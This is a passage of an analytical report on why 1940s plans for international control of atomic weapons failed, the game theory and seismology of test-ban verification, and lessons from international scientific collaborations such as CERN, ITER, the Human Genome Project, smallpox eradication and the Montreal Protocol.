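Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired a committee to work out an American position. A panel led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company in Tennessee, advised the committee. Oppenheimer was the panel's physicist and its main source of ideas. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 is the most detailed plan for international control that the Americans produced.

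The report argued that inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to work out which of thousands of legal activities were covers for making a bomb. The plan would bar countries from all dangerous activities, and an Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for bomb materials. Violations would then be much easier to detect, because any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff could recognise new dangers.

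Countries could still build power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The panel wrongly believed that this was possible. Because a country might seize the authority's plants on its territory, the authority would spread them around the world in a "strategic balance". If the system collapsed, several countries would then have plants and none would have a decisive lead.

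Under the plan, the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, with the bombs last. The plan set no date for the country to stop making bombs. It also did not mention punishment, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. On 14 June 1946 he presented what became known as the Baruch Plan to the commission, telling it that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, put forward a very different proposal.

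| Issue | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other resources, including the Soviet Union's | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages as controls take effect | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Control | A UN authority runs dangerous activities and inspects or licenses the rest | Two committees under the Security Council, with detailed measures to follow the ban |
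| Punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |

The order of the steps was the hardest problem. Gosling explains that the Soviets argued the negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to force other countries to accept its plan. The Americans would not give up their bombs in exchange for a promise that nobody could check. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the Soviets had a point. He wrote that they held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium reserves, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Americans could have learned a great deal from the survey and then stopped before giving up much themselves.

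The two sides also argued at length about the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no Security Council vote would settle that. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. The Soviets saw the veto as protection against an organisation in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, expected the United States to control the international authority in practice.

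Both countries kept working on weapons while they talked, and the United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July. In November, after the Americans criticised the Soviet proposals for lacking any means of checking compliance, the Soviets added permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, shows that he personally approved this change. At the end of December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had no realistic chance of adoption, though debate continued into 1948.

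### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. The most widely applicable is a conflict between transparency and security, an idea they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The United States needed enough access to the Soviet Union to be sure that nobody there was secretly making bombs. Inspectors with that much access would also have learned where the mines and factories were, and a country with atomic bombs could then have attacked them. Looser inspection would have protected the Soviets but left the Americans unsure, and there may have been no level of inspection that both could accept.

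The Soviet fear had some basis. Several American generals favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, called for the United States to threaten one. The United States held back partly because it had very few bombs and its planners did not know enough about the Soviet Union to choose targets. Inspections would have given them that information.

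Support for control was also weak on both sides. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and one war plan assumed it would last until 1956, so preventing an arms race did not seem urgent. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies made both sides more suspicious.

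Domestic politics also hindered cooperation. The American scientists who had campaigned for international control put much of their effort in 1946 into the fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. They won a civilian commission, but the act that created it also ended atomic cooperation with Britain.

Some of the Americans behind the offer were more sincere than others. A 1972 foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the offer "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed in it, but find that by mid-1946 Truman's administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviets were. They doubt that better policymaking would have secured an agreement. Doing so would probably have taken a much larger change,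 such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

They admit that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their conclusion is convincing for 1946, because Stalin's files and Gromyko's recollection both support it. It is less secure for 1944, when Bohr made his appeals, because the Soviet project was still small, nobody had proved that a bomb would work, and the two countries were fighting a common enemy.

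### What countries agreed later

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Later agreements required much less of governments. In 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. The agency inspects plants but does not own them. An online essay on the period, *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, describes the agency as much weaker than the authority planned in 1946.

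In August 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which are harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the same three powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. France and China, the other two nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972.

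These agreements avoided the disputes that had defeated the Baruch Plan. None of them made a nuclear power give up its existing weapons, so nobody had to disarm first. They also required little or no inspection inside the Soviet Union. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, and non-proliferation inspections applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons.

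When cooperation failed, a huge arms race followed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The weapons spread to new countries more slowly than many people had feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, though American and Soviet promises to defend their allies also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb.

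### Did the bomb damage cooperation or force it?

The Manhattan Project may have badly damaged cooperation. The United States hid the bomb from its Soviet ally and used it without offering to share control. The project also gave the United States a monopoly, so any sequence of steps towards disarmament would favour one side. The Americans shut out even Britain, their closest partner, once they could manage alone. But the Soviet Union and the United States would probably have fallen out over Poland and Germany anyway, and Stalin's objection to foreign inspectors did not depend on how the Americans had behaved.

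The opposite reading is that countries negotiated only because the bomb existed. No other weapon in the 1940s produced official proposals as radical as these, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the debate got as far as it did. The United States, the only country with the bomb, offered at least on paper to hand it to an international body. It is hard to imagine Congress or the public taking such an idea seriously without Hiroshima.

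The second reading explains why the talks began, but the talks produced no agreement for more than a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on testing only when each could destroy much of the other, and by then a deal no longer required one side to trust the other with a monopoly. Shared danger seems to have helped cooperation most when it was roughly equal. A successful crash programme tends to make the danger unequal, at least for a time, because its purpose is to get one country to the goal first.

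## Can a research programme produce cooperation between states?

Only one country had to succeed for the atomic bomb to be built, but many of the benefits that countries seek from cooperation depend on several or all of them succeeding. Economists call such shared benefits public goods because it is hard to keep anyone from enjoying them, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others.

### Best shots, sums and weakest links

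Economists had usually assumed that public goods were summation goods, meaning that the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other kinds. The amount of a best-shot good depends on the largest single contribution, and the amount of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest.

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied these ideas to countries. Asteroid defence is a best-shot good, because one country with a suitable spacecraft could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the others. Limiting climate change is a summation good, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

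Suppose ten countries each attempt a task, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9. A best-shot good fails only if all ten countries fail, which has a probability of 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. A summation good reaches nine-tenths of its full amount on average. A weakest-link good requires all ten to succeed, which has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35.

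A crash programme in one country does little for a weakest-link good, which depends on every country succeeding. If ten countries each have an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 per cent. Making one country certain to succeed would raise that only to 39 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, every country would need about a 99 per cent chance of success.

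But the arithmetic treats each country's chance of success as fixed, when countries can choose how hard to try. Hirshleifer showed that people who contribute voluntarily tend to provide too little of a public good, and that this problem is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A country that neglects its part of a weakest-link good gets less of the good too, because no other country can make up the difference. With a best-shot good, each country is tempted to wait for another to provide it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this theory with players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

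This is encouraging for weakest-link goods that every country wants and can afford, but less so when a country can gain by cheating. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* treats a worldwide ban on biological weapons research as a weakest-link good, since one country that continued the research could endanger the rest. The ban differs from polio eradication, though, because a government might well hope to benefit from a secret weapon, and none benefits from keeping polio. Barrett discusses such cases in a separate chapter and calls them "mutual restraint".

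### A race between two countries

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two countries each decide whether to race for a weapon or hold back. The table lists their payoffs in arbitrary units, with the first country's first.

| | Second country holds back | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First country races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does: 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) writes that when countries play it only once, with no authority above them, the result is "fatal to the collective good".

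Verification lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose a country holding back has a probability *q* of catching a cheat in time to join the race, after which both get 1. The cheat then gets 4 with probability 1 − *q* and 1 with probability *q*, an average of 4 − 3*q*. Mutual restraint gives each country 3, so cheating on a restrained partner brings no gain once *q* reaches one third. On these numbers, even a detection system that missed two thirds of cheats would remove the incentive.

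The required *q* depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*q* on average, and *q* has to reach seven-ninths, or about 0.78. If winning alone is worth 100, *q* has to reach 0.98. An agreement about a weapon that would give one country a decisive lead therefore needs much better detection than an agreement about a weapon that would give it only a small advantage.

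Even then, the countries may not cooperate. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 1 if it notices in time and 0 if it doesn't, which averages *q*. If it races from the start, it gets 1. So as long as *q* is below 1, a country that expects its rival to race does better to race too. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing course alone. Above the threshold, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

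Better detection does reduce how much the two countries need to trust each other. Let *p* be a country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. The average payoff is 3*p* + *q*(1 − *p*) for holding back and (4 − 3*q*)*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above (1 − *q*)/2*q*. The table shows how high *p* must be for this prize and for the larger one.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if winning alone pays 4 | Confidence needed if winning alone pays 10 |
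|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No level is enough |
| 80% | 13% | 50% |
| 90% | 6% | 8% |
| 95% | 3% | 3% |

With very good detection, a government could do better by holding back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. But it would still need to believe there was at least a few per cent chance that its rival would hold back, and detection can't supply that confidence. A government that is certain its rival will race will always race. The game also makes cooperation easier than it is in real life in some ways, because it has only two players, both know the payoffs, and nobody ever accuses an innocent country.

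### Measuring underground explosions

Seismologists have spent more than sixty years trying to raise *q* for nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which are hard to police because a small explosion can look like an earthquake.

The American research effort began before that treaty. In 1959 a panel led by Lloyd Berkner reviewed ways to improve detection. In *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, Berkner, Benioff and colleagues urged the government to set up sample detection networks without delay, and to supply new instruments to existing stations even if it had to act alone. According to the National Academies' *Research Support History*, the Pentagon started a research programme in September 1959 that soon led to a project called VELA, which aimed to detect smaller explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes, and develop methods for inspecting suspicious sites.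 According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, VELA's network of standard seismographs peaked in the early 1970s at about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world.

By the end of the 1960s, seismologists had reached the detection capability that the United States had wanted in 1963 for a full test ban. Governments did not finish negotiating such a ban until 1996.

In between, they argued about a more limited treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that large, but they also had to measure its size. Seismologists averaged the magnitudes recorded at many stations and converted the average into explosive power, using a formula based on earlier tests of known size (van der Vink and Paine, *The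 Politics of Verification*, 1993).

Most of those earlier tests were in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. An explosion of the same size at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, produced a stronger signal. American scientists had known of the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula made an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska look like 300 kilotons. But in 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to reduce the risk of underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, van der Vink and Paine argue, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990, although the measurements were consistent with tests of 150 kilotons or less.

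False alarms also weaken the case for restraint in the game. If there is a one-in-four chance that a false alarm will start a race between two countries that are both holding back, restraint yields only 2.5 on average, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from one third to one half. A panel that sets its detector to raise an alarm on weaker evidence, as a precaution, may therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

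Random error was a separate problem. The usual method was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be twice the legal limit. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 kilotons or less was under one in forty, and the error was just as likely to make a violation look larger than it was. Seismologists could also reduce the error by combining measurements from different kinds of seismic wave. Two independent measurements would cut the factor of two to 1.6, and three to 1.5.

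### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Ronald Reagan's administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and engineers calculated the explosion's power from the wave's speed. The administration expected the estimate to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats who disagreed about verification. They decided that each country would let the other measure one of its nuclear tests at the site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The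 second followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The White House announced that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX, the American method of measuring a test's yield, to be effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty, while Soviet seismic instruments put it at the planned 140. The CORRTEX reading was within its stated margin of error, but so were the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

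The experiment was possible only because relations had already improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the agreement cannot be credited to solving a technical problem alone. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", not the measuring techniques. Participants may remember such events fondly, but his view fits the game, in which the countries also need some confidence in each other.

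Van der Vink and Paine go further. They argue that the main obstacle to a full ban was that several American administrations wanted to keep testing, not that a ban was hard to verify. CORRTEX could not catch a secret test, since someone has to drill the hole and install the cable beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a full ban, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this limitation as a virtue, because the more time negotiators spent on methods that were useless for a full ban, the easier it would be to resist one.

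Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. In 1986 the group agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Soviet test site. In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve more under government control, and the White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union. The group's involvement gave Paine a reason to stress the value of seismology. But Gaffney was on the other side of the dispute, so his account of the delaying tactic is strong evidence that it was used.

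### A global network and its limits

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and created an international monitoring network. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. These detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026).

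In a speech to diplomats that February, Robert Floyd, who runs the organisation responsible for the network, counted more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced tests in the thirty years since (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). He attributed the change to verification, which overstates the network's role, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the network existed. The network probably did more to help the ban last, by assuring each government that the others were not carrying out large tests.

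Very small explosions remain a problem. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network had detected two tiny seismic events, twelve seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the test's alleged magnitude at 2.75. Floyd said the events were far below the 500-tonne level and that the network's data alone could not show what had caused them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a firm denial by one of its ambassadors.

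The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site only once it has entered into force, and nine countries, including the United States and China, still have to ratify it. An inspection could help settle the dispute over the American accusation against China. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the accusation, and that President Trump has responded by threatening to resume tests "on an equal basis".

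On 30 September 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of "decoupled" tests, in which a country explodes a bomb in a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic signal (NNSA, 2026). The agency says China used this method in 2020. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a single-source report that China had suggested the two countries visit each other's nuclear facilities. Visits to the test sites might settle more than new sensors would, but both governments would have to allow them.

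### Is cooperation a technical goal?

The test ban combines two tasks that are easy to confuse: detecting nuclear explosions and getting countries to stop testing. Only detection, which is a technical problem, fits the six conditions behind the Manhattan Project fairly well.

| Condition | Detecting nuclear tests | Getting countries to stop testing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science known | Yes | Partly |
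| One object with a clear test | Mostly | No |
| Sponsor is the user | Yes | No |
| One authority over money and priority | Yes | No |
| Parallel routes affordable | Yes | Partly |
| Nobody outside has to consent | Mostly | No |

Engineers can check their instruments by setting off an explosion of known size, but there is no equivalent way to check whether states will keep refraining from nuclear tests. Thirty years without a test do not prove that nobody will conduct one next year. The American government could fund VELA, run it and use its results, whereas a ban depends on many governments, and no higher authority can order them to comply. Game theorists can describe the conditions under which restraint benefits a state, but they have no reliable way to move two suspicious governments from mutual racing to mutual restraint.

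The most serious obstacle is that an agreement requires other countries' consent. A programme to produce cooperation would have to persuade hostile governments, which the bomb's designers did not have to do. More money might pay for better proposals and more negotiators, but a government that prefers to race can still refuse to agree.

Research can even postpone a decision, because officials who dislike an agreement can always ask for more accurate instruments and can demand more accuracy as the instruments improve. In the 1970s the Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor-of-two error good enough for the 150-kiloton treaty. Ten years later the Reagan administration considered that error too large, even though better methods were available.

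### What a programme could still supply

A more modest programme could still aim to make agreement easier without guaranteeing it. The strongest argument for one is that governments' choices depend partly on facts that research can change.

Verification tools are the clearest example. A country can develop many of them alone, as the United States did with VELA, and use them for intelligence even if no treaty follows. Data from the test-ban network also help with tsunami warnings. Research can also make inspections less intrusive. Fear of revealing too much was one reason the 1946 negotiations over the bomb failed, and an instrument that measures only the size of an explosion reveals less than an inspector who can go anywhere. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that any American government project to build AGI include a team working on ways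 to verify international limits.

A cheap substitute can remove both countries' reason to race, even if neither can detect what the other is doing. Suppose a new technology adds 1.5 to what a country gets from holding back, whatever its rival does. Holding back is then worth 4.5, against 4 for racing, if the rival holds back, and 1.5, against 1 for racing, if the rival races. Clean power that costs less than coal would work this way. A full substitute for weapons is much harder to find, and if racing alone were worth 10, the substitute would have to add more than 7. But partial substitutes exist. In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories received new computers and experimental facilities to keep old warheads reliable without exploding them, which made a test ban easier for the US government to accept.

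Shared knowledge can also change what governments believe about the game. Better information might, for example, have prevented some of the American build-up over the missile gap. If research convinced two governments that racing each other would leave each worse off than falling behind, mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium, but either government's threat to join a race would also be harder to believe. Joint research may help because officials find it harder to dismiss measurements their own scientists helped make. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* reported that in 1988 Soviet scientists in California used seismic instruments to detect a conventional explosion 130 miles away in Nevada. Scientists from both countries said the experiment showed that a full ban on nuclear tests could be verified.

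Such research has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be needed. When Gorbachev offered to stop nuclear testing in 1985, seismologists had been working on detection for 25 years. If they had started only then, opponents of a test ban would have had a much better argument. Sponsors could also make it harder for governments to delay by asking them to state in advance what level of detection would satisfy them, and by publishing their answers.

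## What have states achieved when they worked together on science and shared dangers?

Since 1945, governments that disagreed about a great deal have together built giant machines, read the human genome, wiped out a disease and phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. None of these projects had a leader who could give orders to every participant, as Groves could on the Manhattan Project, so each needed another way to get countries to contribute and stay.

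| Project | Who took part | Cost | Period | Result | Rivals among the participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 25 member states, up from 12 | More than 1 billion Swiss francs a year | 1954 to now | Discovery of the Higgs boson, among others | France and West Germany; later also American and Soviet scientists |
| ITER | Seven members, one of them the EU | No agreed total; €25.8 billion for Europe's share | Treaty signed in 2006; plan runs to 2059 | Still under construction | United States, Russia and China |
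| Human Genome Project | Laboratories in six countries | $3.8 billion from the US Congress, plus other countries' spending | 1990 to 2003 | About 92 per cent of the human DNA sequence | United States and China, though China did only about 1 per cent |
| Smallpox eradication | Nearly every country | About $300 million from 1967 on | 1959 to 1980 | No more smallpox | United States and Soviet Union |
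| Montreal Protocol | 197 countries and the EU | About $5 billion in aid, plus industry's own costs | 1987 to now | About 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals phased out | United States, Soviet Union and China |

### Paying in cash and paying in parts

Twelve European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because none of them could easily afford the biggest accelerators alone. The founders included France and West Germany, nine years after the Second World War. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so no member has to fear that another will use it to develop a weapon. Each member pays in cash, roughly in proportion to its national income, and CERN's managers decide how to spend the money.

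This arrangement has supported very long projects. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. It started in September 2008, broke down nine days later, and took more than a year to repair. In 2012 it led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. The United States had tried to build a larger collider by itself in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after about $2 billion had been spent. American physicists then joined the European project, and their government contributed money and magnets.

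ITER, in southern France, is an experimental reactor for fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as in the Sun. Its designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The project goes back to the first summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985. According to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the United States left in 1998 because of the estimated €10 billion cost and returned in 2003, after a redesign had halved the estimate. The partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build it.

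Europe contributes almost half of the cost of building ITER, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States split the rest equally, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). The members mostly contribute finished parts rather than money. These parts make up more than 90 per cent of the hardware, and each member orders its share through its own national agency. Governments like this arrangement because their own companies get the contracts and learn how to build fusion machines.

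The drawback of ITER's structure is that nobody is really in charge. Iotti, who was chairing ITER's governing council at the time, described the project in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* as "a loose collaboration of competing interests". He wrote that the director-general was in theory responsible for everything but could not control the national agencies, any of which could effectively block a decision. Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together* gives an example from 2012. Europe's agency had to construct the reactor building, but ITER's central office could not tell it what to build until the other agencies described the equipment that had to fit inside. When a new technical director arrived in 2011, he found that those agencies had not supplied "a single piece of data".

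Paying in parts also means that nobody knows what ITER costs, because each member values its contribution in its own currency. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that American estimates of the cost of a 9.1 per cent share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The European Court of Auditors puts the cost of Europe's share at €25.8 billion, up from €21.6 billion a year earlier at the same prices. If the other members' parts were as expensive to make as Europe's, the total would be more than €50 billion. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, declined to give a figure in 2024.

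Barabaschi announced a new schedule. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have produced its first plasma, the very hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2025. It will now start research in 2034. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the 2025 run would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, so the nine-year gap between these dates overstates the delay. Full magnetic energy has been delayed by three years, to 2036, and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that matters for power stations, by four years, to 2039. The earlier plan was already late, because the partners expected a first plasma in 2016 when they signed the treaty in 2006.

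Contributing parts instead of money is only one cause of ITER's delays. The pandemic closed factories, some components needed repairs, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator halted assembly for a time over radiation shielding. In-kind contributions can work, as they did at CERN, where universities and institutes in dozens of countries supplied much of the collider's detectors. But CERN already had decades of experience, while ITER was setting up a new organisation before its design was finished. Iotti thought that starting this way did more harm than the form of the agreement.

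Construction has gone better recently. The reactor's core consists of nine large sections, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that the seventh followed in late November and that the last two should be in place by mid-2027. The treaty, however, expires in 2042. The council can extend it by ten years, but the new plan runs to 2059, so the members will eventually have to negotiate again, and the auditors warn that some might refuse.

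### Giving the data away

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion chemical "letters" of human DNA. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China took different stretches of the genome, with the Americans and the British doing most of the work.

Scientists normally keep their data private until they have published an article about it. With many laboratories working on one sequence, that habit would have led to duplication and quarrels over ownership. In 1996 the Human Genome Project's leading scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequence data in public databases within 24 hours. Stanford Social Innovation Review credits the rule with making early release the norm across the field. The rule also made hoarding easy to spot, since a laboratory that released no data for a week was breaking the agreement.

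The rule's weakness was that outsiders could use the data without giving anything back. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would finish the genome in three years, well before the public project's target of 2005. Celera planned to sell access to its version and could combine its data with whatever the public laboratories released. The public project's funders responded by adding money and moving their deadline forward, and in June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. The public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

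Celera and the public project were in a bitter race, although Stanford Social Innovation Review calls Celera's effort "complementary". The race sped up the public project, so outside competition can help a joint effort. Open data also proved worth defending. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and kept under its own terms for a time, with genes in the public databases from the start. Celera's genes led to 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development.

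The Stanford Social Innovation Review article also says that the $3.8 billion from Congress helped drive $796 billion in economic impact. That figure is a poor measure of the project's effect, because some of the genomics industry would have developed without it, though probably later.

### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, and the WHO adopted the goal the following year. Little had happened by the mid-1960s, when the disease still killed about two million people a year. In 1967 the WHO began an intensified programme under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for campaigns in twenty countries of West and Central Africa.

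The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in every country affected by smallpox. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine to do that, so he used it only where the disease was. His teams looked for cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated their contacts and the people around those contacts, a method that became known as ring vaccination. It works for smallpox because patients have an unmistakable rash and rarely infect anyone before they are visibly ill, and because the vaccine can protect people even a few days after exposure. Countries with very weak health services could therefore succeed, because they could stop an outbreak without reaching the whole population.

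Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, meaning that failure in any one country could have defeated the whole programme. But no government wanted to keep smallpox, and the campaign was cheap. From 1967 it cost about $300 million in total, of which the affected countries paid roughly two thirds. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop vaccinating their own people once the disease had gone. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

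The same organisation failed with malaria. It began a global eradication campaign in 1955 and abandoned the goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides and many countries could not keep up the spraying. Polio has also been harder to eradicate. The campaign against it began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, but most infected people have no symptoms, so health workers can't stop the virus just by vaccinating people around each known case. Wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Governments were willing to cooperate against all three diseases, and much of the difference in results came from biology.

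### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

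The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits more than a hundred times as large, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cuts by the United States would have been well worth the money even if no other country had joined in. The danger was that factories would move to countries outside the treaty.

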